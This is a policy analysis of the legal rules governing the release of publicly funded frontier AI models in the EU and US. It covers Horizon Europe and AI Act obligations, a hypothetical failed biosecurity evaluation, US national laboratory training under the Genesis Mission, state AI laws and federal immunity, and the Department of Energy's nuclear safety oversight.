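EuroHPC's 2024 competition for start-ups was more flexible. CORDIS, the EU's research news service, reported in *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* that winners had to either release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. A winner could therefore have withheld a dangerous model and published its findings instead.

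Most users of the EU's computing time at a gigafactory will have no duty to release anything. The regulation gives free access to public bodies, smaller companies and some EU-funded industrial research without requiring release, although EuroHPC JU's Governing Board could add that condition. EuroHPC JU generally asks free users of its existing machines for a final report and an acknowledgement in their publications, and a team can provide both without publishing its model's weights.

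### Horizon Europe's open-science terms

Horizon Europe is the EU's main research programme. The *Horizon Europe Open Science Guide* lists two mandatory practices: open access to publications, and open access to data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Other practices, such as sharing work early, are only recommended.

Weights probably do not count as data under these terms. *Annex 5 Specific Rules* (2022), the European Institute of Innovation and Technology's version of the standard grant conditions, defines research outputs as publications, data or "other engineered results". It gives models and software as examples of the last group. The duty to open up data would therefore cover a project's training texts or test results, where the project has the right to share them, but not the model.

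A broader duty that does cover the model requires grant holders to share their results publicly as soon as feasible, subject to restrictions for intellectual property, security rules or legitimate interests. A university could reasonably claim a legitimate interest in not helping someone make a biological weapon, or in avoiding a fine under the AI Act. If the funder had attached a security recommendation restricting disclosure of the information, the university would also need the funder's written approval to publish it.

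Researchers must also provide "digital or physical access" to the results needed to check their published conclusions, unless exceptions apply, according to the University of Trento's *OpenScience obligations Horizon Europe* (2024). A university could comply by letting reviewers test the model in a secure room.

The same summary includes a rule for public emergencies, under which the funder can demand immediate open access to all research outputs. In a pandemic, those outputs could include a model that is good at biology. If an exception applies, the project can instead give access on fair terms to the organisations that need the model to respond to the emergency, which would be much safer.

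A project that withholds its model from the public may still have to share it with the EU. Under the EIT version, EU institutions can use a Horizon Europe project's results free of charge to develop and monitor policy, if the use is non-commercial. Sharing the weights would put them on at least one more set of computers that needed protecting.

These terms can change between grants. The European Commission's *General Model Grant Agreement for the Horizon Europe Programme* is dated 1 June 2026, and individual calls can add open-science conditions.

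### The American rules

The US Department of Energy's public-access rules also mainly cover papers and data. Under DOE's 2023 plan, researchers it funds must make peer-reviewed articles free to read on publication and share the data needed to validate them. The plan describes data as recorded factual material, which does not describe model weights well. It allows limits on sharing for reasons such as privacy, intellectual property and security.

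DOE's computing centres traditionally give outside users free machine time if they intend to publish their results, and charge them the full cost if they want to keep the results private. A paper about a model would normally count as publishing the results, even if the weights stayed on the laboratory's servers.

The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 treats models mainly as assets to protect. It requires the Secretary of Energy to run the mission's computing platform under rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners who use the mission's models, data or computers must also follow classification, privacy and export-control rules. The order calls for policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets but does not require anyone to publish weights. A laboratory that trained a model on Solstice would therefore be freer to withhold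 it than EUROPA's developers are.

### How the AI Act treats open models

The AI Act neither requires nor forbids open release, but it reduces the paperwork for open models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a free and open-source model does not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. If the provider is outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

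A systemic-risk model gets none of these exemptions. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that an open-source licence is not enough to excuse such a model from its obligations.

A model qualifies as free and open-source only if its provider publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Anyone must be able to use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The Commission also looks for indirect payment. For example, a model does not qualify if it is free for academics but not for businesses, or if the provider offers it only on its own website and shows users paid advertisements there.

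The Commission allows some precautions. A provider can verify users before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The licence can also prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

Neither precaution is likely to stop a determined person. Verified users must be free to redistribute the model, so any of them could post it publicly. Someone planning a biological attack is also unlikely to comply with a licence.

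The rule on discrimination is also in tension with Article 12b(11), which provides for access by European users. Restricting downloads to Europeans could satisfy that article but fail the Commission's test for open source. Failing the test would add no duties under the AI Act for a systemic-risk model, but it could matter if a funder had promised an open-source model, as the European Commission has for EUROPA.

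### A failed biology test a month before release

Suppose a university leads a consortium that trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP at a gigafactory in 2029. The consortium has a Horizon Europe grant and free computing time under Article 12b(11), and has promised to publish the weights on 1 June. The university is the provider and has signed the EU's code of practice. On 1 May, outside evaluators report that the model gives a biology student much better help with making a dangerous virus than any model available for download. The university's safety framework treats that level of risk as unacceptable.

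The AI Act's safety duties should prevail, so the university should not publish on 1 June. Under the code of practice published by the European Commission, a signatory can release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add protections and assess the risks again.

The grant terms are easy to reconcile with withholding a model, because they allow exceptions for security rules and legitimate interests and require the whole project to comply with EU law. Article 12b(11) of the gigafactory regulation is harder to reconcile, because that regulation has the same legal rank as the AI Act. But the article sets no release date, so a delay breaches neither law. The regulation also cites the AI Act in its opening, so a court would have little reason to read it as an instruction to ignore the Act's safety duties.

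The university's position would be less clear if it had not signed the Code. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not expressly bar them from publishing a model that fails a particular test, so a non-signatory could argue that its other protections were enough.

The university decides whether to release the model. No provider needs the AI Office's approval before releasing a model. Under the Code, the university would have to send the office a report justifying the release and including all relevant test results, so it could not honestly leave out the failed test. The report would also have to explain how the university made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it, which would reveal any pressure from a funder.

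The weakness is that the report is due only by the day of release. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office can discuss the problem with the provider before the Commission uses its powers to restrict or recall a model. If the provider offers to take certain precautions, the Commission can make them binding. These steps would be far more useful before 1 June than after, so the university would do well to call the AI Office in early May, even though the Code does not require it.

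Under the EIT version of the grant terms, a partner must give the other partners 15 days' notice before publishing results, and any of them can object if publication would significantly harm its legitimate interests. But if several partners own the model jointly, each can by default license it to outsiders after giving the other owners 45 days' notice and fair compensation. A consortium that might need to withhold its weights should remove that default in its own agreement.

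The team probably couldn't fix the model well enough in time to publish the weights. Refusal training would take only days, but under the Code, protections should withstand fine-tuning attacks, so this training might be adequate only if the model stays on the university's own servers. Filtering the training data would mean training the model again from scratch, which would take about 70 days on a third of a gigafactory with 25,000 H100s, plus any time in the queue.

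**Would the university have to repay the money?** Full repayment is very unlikely. Articles 27 and 28 of the EU's standard grant agreement cover rejected costs and grant reductions (European Commission, *Annotated Grant Agreement*, 2024). A reduction generally requires a serious breach, such as ignoring the conditions of the call, and must be proportionate. A well-documented delay for safety reasons should not count as a serious breach, particularly if the university first asks the funder to change the release date. The risk would be greater if the call required open weights and the university refused ever to publish them.

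The free computing time could be a larger worry. The run would use about 14 million H100-hours, worth around $42 million at $3 an hour. Article 12b does not provide for repayment, so any duty to repay would have to come from the terms of the award. Few universities could repay that much, and one that feared having to do so might persuade itself that the model was safe.

### Is openness worth the risk?

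The European Commission argues that an open EUROPA model would make advanced AI more accessible to businesses, researchers and public institutions in all the EU's languages. Releasing the weights is particularly valuable for this because a ministry can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending confidential files to anyone, and a university can adapt it to a language that commercial developers neglect. Both can keep using it after the original project runs out of money. Outside researchers can also examine how the model works internally, which they cannot do from its answers alone.

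Taxpayers also have a fair claim to a model they paid for. That claim is weaker if the model could help someone kill many people, but a funder should not accept vague talk of risk as a reason to withhold a model. A company in the consortium might, for example, prefer closed weights because it wants to sell access.

The safety benefit of withholding a model depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is freely available, withholding a European one deprives legitimate users of it and barely inconveniences an attacker. The Code lets providers take this into account, since it suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market. In the example, the evaluators had already made that comparison and found that the new model was more dangerous.

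The argument against publishing is strongest when the provider is uncertain. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing and for people getting around its protections. If the university runs the model on its own servers, it can correct a mistake by blocking a newly discovered technique or switching the model off. If it publishes the weights, the margin has to cover everything that other people might add over the following years, including better tools and further training. That is very hard to estimate, and the university couldn't withdraw the weights if its estimate turned out to be wrong.

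The Code also gives a university with little money left an unfortunate incentive to publish its model, because the security commitment ends on publication and the university could then spend less on security.

### Alternatives to full release

A provider has several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The Code mentions some, including limiting access to vetted users and withholding the weights at first.

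| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Can the provider reverse it? | Would it satisfy Article 12b(11)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Run, study and modify the model | No | Yes |
| Staged release | Use a smaller or hosted version first, then download the weights | Until the weights are out | Probably |
| Vetted download | Run and modify the model after approval | Only until somebody leaks it | Probably, if enough users qualify |
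| Hosted access | Send requests to the provider's servers | Yes | Arguably |
| Open data and code, closed weights | Study the method, or repeat the training | Not for the data and code | Probably not on its own |

Staged release gives the provider time to learn from early use. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions over nine months, from the smallest to the largest. Staged release is a good way to handle uncertainty, but a poor response when a model has clearly failed a test. In that case it only postpones the harm, unless something changes between stages, such as a new protection or the release of an equally capable model by someone else.

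Vetted downloads are the least reliable of the closed arrangements. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A public project that gave copies to authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe would have the same problem on a larger scale, because a single careless or hostile employee at any approved organisation could release the weights.

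Hosted access is much safer than open release because the weights stay in one place, and the provider can check who its users are, block dangerous requests and close accounts. The provider also has to pay for the chips. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, serving 10,000 researchers who each generated a million tokens a month would take about 22,500 H100-hours a month. At $3 an hour, that would cost $67,500 a month, or about $810,000 a year, which the EU could afford but most research groups could not. EuroHPC JU could cover it with some of the gigafactory time it has set aside for AI services.

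Hosted access does not give outside researchers everything they need, but the provider can offer more to a small group. The Code already requires providers to give suitable independent evaluators free access to the released model, and to its version with the fewest safety protections, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The evaluators can work through the provider's servers or on its premises. Some could be specialists in smaller European languages, who might notice failures that the original team missed.

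A project can also be open about its work without publishing the weights. OpenEuroLLM defines "truly open" to include data, documentation, training and testing code, and evaluation metrics. These let other researchers check how a team built its model and reuse much of the work. They could also repeat the training, though in the example that would cost about $42 million in computing time. That cost would stop a lone attacker but not a government, and it will fall as training becomes more efficient. The team would still need to remove dangerous biological material from the data before publishing it.

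The university in the example would do best to combine these arrangements. If a new assessment found it acceptable, the university could open a hosted version with strong protections to vetted European users on 1 June. It could also publish the code, the screened data and a summary of the failed test that omits the dangerous details. Every six months, on the same schedule as the Code's regular reports, it could reconsider whether to release the weights.

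### Putting the exception in the award

Funders could prevent most of these disputes by settling the question before training starts. METR found that AI companies' safety policies include conditions for halting deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate protections are ready. A public competition could ask for the same commitment and require the winner to publish the weights unless the winner's safety framework rules that out, in which case the winner would provide hosted access instead.

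The terms should also say that a winner that withholds its model in good faith does not have to repay its grant or computing time. To discourage winners from making excuses to withhold a model for commercial gain, the terms could require them to show their test results to evaluators who have no stake in the model.

EuroHPC JU's Governing Board could adopt such terms for the EU's computing time at the gigafactories. EUROPA won its award under the existing terms, but its model is not due until 2027, so the Commission and Domyn still have time to agree in writing what will happen if the model fails a test.

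## Could US national laboratories become frontier developers, and which rules would bind them?

A US national laboratory could train a model above 10^26 operations once Solstice is running, but no laboratory appears to have announced such a run. The Argonne-trained language models whose sizes are public used less than a thousandth of that compute.

If a laboratory crossed the threshold, the Department of Energy (DOE)'s contracts and directives would bind it more firmly than any safety law. California's and New York's laws do not cover federal agencies. The contractors that run the laboratories could probably claim federal immunity from them, but a company that trained its own model on a DOE machine could not.

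### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

In July 2024 DOE published a road map for FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). The plan was to prepare the laboratories' data for AI, build new supercomputers, train safe and trustworthy models on them, and apply the models to science, energy and national security. It depended on money from Congress (Dabbs, 2024, *DOE proposes AI to accelerate energy research*). Utility Dive reported that a bipartisan bill, the Department of Energy AI Act, would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years. Congress never passed the bill, which lapsed in January 2025.

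FASST's supporters wanted DOE to build general models. In *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, Stevens (2024) proposed one family of models for open science and another for national security, both trained on general text and computer code as well as scientific data. He argued that private companies alone would not meet DOE's needs. He also wanted DOE to be a "trusted neutral party" that could advise the government on regulating AI, but it would be harder for DOE to stay neutral once it was a developer itself.

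President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), overlaps with much of FASST but does not mention it. The order directs the Secretary of Energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, combining supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific data, AI agents and models. The platform must support "large-scale model training", but the models the order describes are scientific and "domain-specific". The order sets security requirements for the platform but has no compute threshold and does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

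The order also provided no funding (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Money has since come from several sources, and some of the sums in the table overlap.

| Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $150 million for DOE and $115 million for its nuclear security agency | AI work, mostly data preparation in DOE's case; Congress passed this before the order |
| December 2025 | Over $320 million | First awards, including $30 million for ModCon and $40 million for a shared cloud |
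| Spring 2026 | $293 million | Call for research teams |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion | Federal commitments announced by the White House |
| July 2026 | Over $800 million | Commitments from companies and other partners |
| October 2026 | $159 million | Twelve larger research projects |

The $5 billion figure covers a wide range of projects and is not a budget for training models, so Genesis is less comparable to FASST than it looks from that figure (Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Future funding is also in dispute. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* shows the administration moving $1.2 billion from DOE's Office of Science to a separate office for AI and quantum technology, which the House spending bill left unfunded. In November, the mission's head, Darío Gil,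 disputed reports that he was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### What the laboratories train

The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), led by Argonne, is the part of Genesis responsible for models. It mostly helps other teams build them. According to ModCon (2026), its four core groups handle partnerships, data standards, scientific workflows and shared AI tools. DOE lists model evaluation, "AI self improvement", and safety and security among the subjects of its technical teams.

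The research projects alongside ModCon are specialised and include models for magnetic fusion, the power grid, quantum magnets and the imaging of materials with X-rays and neutrons. Their training compute does not appear to be public, but a model that could only predict the behaviour of a fusion plasma would be too narrow for the state laws to cover, however much compute it used.

AuroraGPT, an Argonne project, is closer to a general-purpose model. Its team trains language models on general text, code and scientific data, mainly using the Aurora supercomputer. ALCF's *AuroraGPT* gives the planned sizes as 8 billion to 400 billion parameters or more. The training runs with published figures are much smaller. A presentation from the project, *AuroraGPT*, describes a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens and another with 2 billion parameters trained on 7 trillion tokens.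 Training the smaller model used at most 520 of Aurora's nodes, about 5% of the machine.

By the 6 · P · D formula, each of these models took 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is below even the European Commission's 10^23 indicator for general-purpose models. The table compares them with three larger models that DOE's plans make conceivable, each assumed to be trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training compute | Share of 10^26 |
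|---|---|---|---|
| AuroraGPT, 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.08% |
| AuroraGPT, 2 billion parameters | 2 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.08% |
| Hypothetical mixture of experts, 1 trillion parameters | 55 billion | 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 5% |
| Hypothetical dense model, 400 billion parameters | 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 36% |
| Hypothetical dense model, 1 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 90% |

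A dense model at the top of AuroraGPT's planned range would exceed the EU threshold but not the US one. Training it on all of Aurora would take about 20 days at 40% utilisation.

### Training, adapting and lending machines

AuroraGPT is a laboratory's own model, but in most other Genesis projects involving large language models, a company does the training and the laboratory has a smaller role than the publicity suggests.

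The most prominent example is Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight language model of about a trillion parameters due for release by the end of 2026 (Arcee AI, *Genesis-Science-1*, 2026). Arcee, a US company, provides the computing power, trains the model and will release it (Arcee AI, *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, 2026). The national laboratories supply data, realistic research tasks and evaluations. Arcee would therefore be the developer under the state laws, even though the model carries the name of a government programme.

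Genesis-Science-1 probably won't reach 10^26 operations. Arcee's previous large model was a mixture of experts. If Genesis-Science-1 is too, and uses 5.5% of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, it would need about 300 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold.

A laboratory can also adapt a finished model. Reflection AI, another US company, has agreed to supply open-weight models that DOE can customise with its own data, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Adapting a model is unlikely to make a laboratory a frontier developer under California's SB 53. The law counts the original training when it classifies a model, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold for a frontier model. A laboratory that used 10^24 operations to fine-tune a company's 10^26 model would fall far short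 of that threshold, and also of the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers.

The agreement with Reflection also lets the company use DOE's computers. It is unclear whether Reflection will train new models on them or only run existing ones for researchers. If Reflection trained a new model, it would be the developer, and DOE, like a cloud provider, would have no duties under either state law.

### Is a run above 10^26 likely?

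The best reason to expect a national laboratory to train a model above the compute threshold is that DOE is acquiring Solstice, which could finish such a run in one to two weeks and is meant partly for training frontier models, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025). DOE is also preparing the software. In its April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, it promises a way to train models with several hundred billion to a trillion parameters. A dense trillion-parameter model would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion training tokens, a realistic amount of data.

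National security could give DOE a motive to train its own frontier model. DOE has classified nuclear data that it could not give to an ordinary AI company, and the infrastructure team plans to support classified work. But DOE could instead bring an existing open-weight model into a classified system and fine-tune it there, which would take far less compute than training one from scratch.

The Department of Energy's spending points towards smaller models. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" for projects on subjects such as fusion, RNA structures, geothermal energy and rugged microchips. Awards of this type are worth $6–15 million over three years, far less than the roughly $210 million cost of renting computing time for a 10^26-operation training run. A laboratory would not pay rent on Solstice,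 but it would have to take the machine away from hundreds of other projects.

Staff would be harder to find than computing time. Stevens used a list of 327 people to illustrate the size of the team behind Meta's Llama 3. AuroraGPT began as an internal research project funded with money Argonne can allocate itself, according to Thakur's *AuroraGPT* (2025). A laboratory would need a much larger team to produce a competitive frontier model, and would have to compete for staff with companies that pay more.

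A laboratory would also have to explain why it needed its own model. The partner commitments the Department of Energy (2026) announced in July include access to companies' models, the best of which are likely to outperform a laboratory's first attempt. Scientists have good reasons to want weights they can inspect and keep, but DOE is meeting that need through Arcee and Reflection. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) also invited other organisations to offer open-weight models for fine-tuning.

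A laboratory-led run above 10^26 therefore looks unlikely in the next two or three years. A run above 10^25 is quite plausible, since AuroraGPT's stated plans would exceed that level. A company could well cross 10^26 on a DOE machine before any laboratory does.

### Who is the developer at a contractor-run laboratory?

Contractors run 16 of DOE's 17 national laboratories. DOE runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, with its own employees. At the contractor-run laboratories, DOE generally owns the site and equipment, sets the main programmes and pays the costs, while the contractor manages the laboratory and employs its staff. For example, UChicago Argonne, LLC, a company controlled by the University of Chicago, runs Argonne.

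An engineer who trains AuroraGPT works for a private contractor but uses a government computer. "Argonne" is only the laboratory's name, so a regulator would have to decide whether to treat the contractor or the Department of Energy as the developer.

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a frontier model or initiates its training. For a project like AuroraGPT, which Argonne chose and funded from its internal research budget, the developer is more likely to be the contractor that runs the lab than DOE. If the Secretary of Energy ordered a training run on Solstice as part of the Genesis Mission, it would be easier to argue that DOE had initiated the training, although the contractor's staff would still carry it out.

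A joint project with industry could add another possible frontier developer. Argonne's introduction to the Department of Energy's *Energy department launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to transform American science and innovation* describes Solstice as hosted on Oracle's cloud. Hosting would not make Oracle the developer. But if engineers from Nvidia and Argonne designed and trained the model together, Nvidia and Argonne's operator could both meet the definition, and SB 53 has no rule for choosing between them.

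The table gives the likely result for each possible developer of a model above 10^26.

| Rule | DOE | Laboratory contractor | Industrial partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Does not apply | Applies on its wording, but immunity probably blocks it | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Does not apply | Same as SB 53, if the model has a link to New York | Applies, if the model has a link to New York |
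| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Revoked | Revoked |
| White House memo on agencies' AI | Applies to uses of AI, whatever the training compute | Applies to AI used on DOE's behalf | Applies only through contracts |
| DOE directives | DOE can change them | Apply if they are in the contract | Apply only by agreement |
| EU AI Act, if the model is on the EU market | Probably applies, but hard to enforce | Probably applies | Applies |

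### What the state laws would require

Both state laws define a "person" as an individual, a company or another non-governmental organisation. DOE is none of these, so it cannot be a frontier developer, but UChicago Argonne, LLC can be one because it is a company. The University of California, which runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a state institution and probably falls outside the definition. The contractor at nearby Livermore is a limited liability company and falls within it, so the two laboratories could have different duties.

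SB 53's $500 million revenue test for large developers includes their affiliates' revenue. Whether DOE's payments for running a laboratory count as revenue is debatable. For Argonne the answer may not matter, because the University of Chicago is an affiliate of the contractor and takes in several billion dollars a year. The contractor could therefore be a large developer, the only kind subject to SB 53's civil penalties, even though it earns nothing from its models.

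A laboratory that did not release its model would have fewer duties, because SB 53 requires developers to publish information about a model only when they release it, but it would still have to report critical safety incidents. SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so much of a laboratory's official work would fall outside the safety plan the law requires of large developers.

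New York's RAISE Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That would include a model trained at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, and probably an Argonne model that New Yorkers could download. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities when doing academic research. A university team that won time on Aurora could use this exemption, but UChicago Argonne, LLC could not easily do so, because it is a university-owned company and is not itself accredited.

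### Would federal immunity block the state laws?

States probably could not apply their AI laws to a model that a national laboratory trained for the Department of Energy (DOE) on a DOE-owned machine. The US Constitution bars states from regulating the federal government directly unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court explained that this protection covers a federally owned facility performing a federal function, even when a private contractor runs it. Ohio won only because Congress had allowed the type of state law involved.

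But contractors do not share all of the government's immunity. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court held that contractors working for DOE, including the operator of Sandia National Laboratories, had to pay state taxes. California could argue that publishing a safety report is, like paying taxes, an ordinary obligation of doing business. The argument is weaker for SB 53 than for a tax, because SB 53 would affect how a laboratory carried out federal research and could require it to disclose information that DOE wanted to keep private.

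The Court has also struck down state laws that single out federal contractors, most recently in *United States v. Washington* (2022), which concerned workers at DOE's Hanford nuclear site. That decision would not help a laboratory much, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act treat federal contractors like everyone else.

Solstice could complicate the analysis because the immunity described in *Goodyear* applies to federally owned facilities, and DOE has not made clear who will own Solstice's hardware. If Oracle owned it and sold part of the capacity commercially, a company training its own product there would be doing private business, so the state laws should apply in full.

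DOE could also settle the matter by contract. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A clause forbidding a laboratory to disclose details of its models could therefore override the duty to publish those details, without a court having to rule on immunity.

### Which federal rules remain?

No federal rule now in force uses training compute to decide whether a laboratory has safety duties. Executive Order 14110 did until it was revoked. Its reporting duty for models covered only companies, so it could have applied to a contractor but not to DOE itself. Solstice would also have exceeded the order's separate threshold for computing clusters, since its 100,000 Blackwell chips have a combined peak 16-bit speed of about 2.5 × 10^20 operations per second.

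The White House's main memo on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21 of April 2025, requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. These are uses in which an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo does not cover national-security systems. If Argonne trained a model with 10^26 operations and posted the weights online, the high-impact rules would have little bearing on the release. They would apply later if, for example, DOE used the model to help control a reactor.

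The Genesis order is stricter about access than about the models. It requires "the highest standards of vetting" for users, and in March 2026 DOE had a group working on a vetting and cybersecurity plan. The Secretary must report to the President every year on the platform's status, users, research results and partnerships, but the required topics do not include model safety or training compute. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order because it expressly creates no enforceable rights.

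DOE issues directives on subjects such as cybersecurity, classified information and foreign visitors, and makes the relevant ones binding by writing them into its laboratory contracts. A contractor that ignores them risks losing its fee and eventually the contract. DOE could use the same method, without a new law, to require a safety assessment before any training run above 10^25 or 10^26 operations, but it does not appear to have done so.

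Some preparation is under way. ALCF lists rigorous evaluation and safety tools among ModCon's products, and people must approve any decision by Genesis-Science-1 that involves safety, security, publication or the use of resources. But the Department of Energy (DOE) document *About Genesis-Science-1* leaves the design and enforcement of controls on open-weight models to the institution responsible for the work, so laboratories could end up with different standards. LawAI, a legal research group, saw the Genesis order as a chance to modernise oversight of research that could be misused, particularly in fields such as biotechnology. A common DOE directive would be a practical first step.

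### Would the EU AI Act reach a laboratory's model?

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of those in California and New York. If Argonne trained the 400-billion-parameter model in the table and posted the weights for anyone to download, the model would be above the EU's threshold but below the two states'. The EU's law could therefore be the first frontier safety law to apply to a US national laboratory.

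DOE would not be exempt as a foreign public body, because the Act excludes foreign authorities only when they use AI systems for law-enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU. The contractor or DOE would also need an authorised representative in the EU, even for an open-weight model.

Argonne could argue, as a university could, that the free release was not a commercial activity or that scientific research was the model's sole purpose. The second argument would be more convincing for a laboratory than for most developers, but only if the model's licence and marketing matched that purpose. DOE wants industry as well as researchers to use the Genesis open models, which weakens the argument for those models.

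It is also unclear who would be the provider of Genesis-Science-1. Arcee plans to release the model, so it is the most obvious candidate. But the Department of Energy (2026) presents the model on its portal as DOE's own first open-weight model for scientific research. If DOE published the weights itself under the Genesis name, it could become the provider instead of Arcee. With 15 trillion training tokens and the assumed 55 billion active parameters, the model's training compute would be half the systemic-risk threshold, so the provider's duties would probably be limited to copyright and a summary of the training data.

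Enforcement against DOE would be difficult. A foreign government can claim immunity from fines, and the Commission would be unlikely to start that dispute over a free research model. A contractor has a weaker claim to immunity but probably few assets in Europe. It would be more practical for the Commission to restrict the model's availability in the EU.

DOE could avoid the question by clearly excluding the EU from the model's licence. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that built the model into a product anyway would become the model's provider. It would take on the safety duties for a model it had not trained, and would depend on a US laboratory for the records needed to fulfil them.

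## Who oversees a government that develops its own frontier models?

In the United States, no independent regulator could stop DOE from training or releasing a dangerous frontier model. Congress could investigate and the President could intervene, but DOE would make most of the safety decisions itself. In the EU, the European Commission would normally supervise such a model, even if the Commission had also chosen the project and helped pay for the computer.

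The US government has faced the same problem with nuclear technology since the 1940s. It has tried several ways of checking its own work, including a trial of outside regulation in the 1990s, and the results are a useful guide to what might work for AI.

### How Congress split nuclear regulation

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, ran the nuclear weapons programme. A 1954 law also required it to promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* page, the AEC tried to ensure safety without rules strict enough to hold back the new industry. Critics increasingly doubted that one agency could both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety.

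The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulating civilian nuclear power, and the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over weapons and research. ERDA became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) in 1977, according to Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and DOE.

The split gave private companies an independent regulator, but DOE inherited the government's own sites along with the authority to regulate them. In 1999, DOE had 3,500 nuclear facilities at 34 sites, according to *Uncertain Future for External Regulation of Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (Jones, 1999), testimony to Congress from its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO). Jones added that essentially all other federal facilities had an outside safety regulator.

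### Partial checks on DOE

Congress has required NRC licences for a few DOE facilities. One is a storage site in Idaho for debris from the Three Mile Island reactor, which partly melted down in 1979. In 1998 Congress also required one for a planned plant that would make reactor fuel from plutonium. It applied the ordinary workplace-safety law to that plant as well, according to a note in *42 U.S.C. · Chapter 73* of the U.S. Code. Congress could likewise require an outside licence for one AI supercomputer, such as Solstice, without changing how DOE runs everything else.

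The main outside check on the weapons sites is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). Congress created the five-seat board in 1988, amid serious concern about conditions at the sites, and deliberately made it an adviser instead of a regulator. It can investigate, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and recommend changes, but the Secretary of Energy can reject its recommendations. It covers facilities that handle nuclear material or waste for defence purposes, so it would not oversee an AI model trained at Argonne.

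The arrangement worked well at first. By November 1998 the DNFSB had made 174 recommendations, and the Secretary had rejected none, according to the board's report to Congress, *Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998). DOE later rejected a 2019 recommendation on the safety of tritium facilities in South Carolina. The DNFSB then asked for yearly progress reports instead, and DOE missed the one due in April 2026.

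The dispute is now about the DNFSB's access to information. In January 2026 the DNFSB told Congress that DOE had not formally denied it any information. In July it reported that DOE had explicitly denied eight requests in the six months since, and called its access problems the most significant in its history (DNFSB, 2026). For example, officials at DOE's nuclear weapons agency refused to share the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. They said the documents were for internal use only.

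The law seems to favour the DNFSB. In an April letter to the Secretary, DNFSB (2026) quoted a requirement that the board be given "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The Secretary can refuse only an individual who lacks a security clearance or does not need the access for their duties. But in a March memo, DOE claimed that the Secretary can also refuse if DOE decides that a subject is outside the DNFSB's jurisdiction. DOE officials have defended particular refusals by saying that a meeting was mostly about other facilities or that a document was part of an unfinished decision.

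Vacancies have weakened the DNFSB further. By August 2026 it had one member left and could not issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a post on a campaigning website that blames administrations of both parties. Some DOE officials have cited the vacancies as a reason not to answer the DNFSB's requests. The government can therefore weaken the board by leaving seats empty and then use the vacancies to justify cooperating less.

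The public also learns less than it did. The DNFSB has stopped posting its resident inspectors' weekly reports while it reviews with DOE how sensitive its documents are, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The access dispute was still unresolved in late November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on the Nevada nuclear site in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

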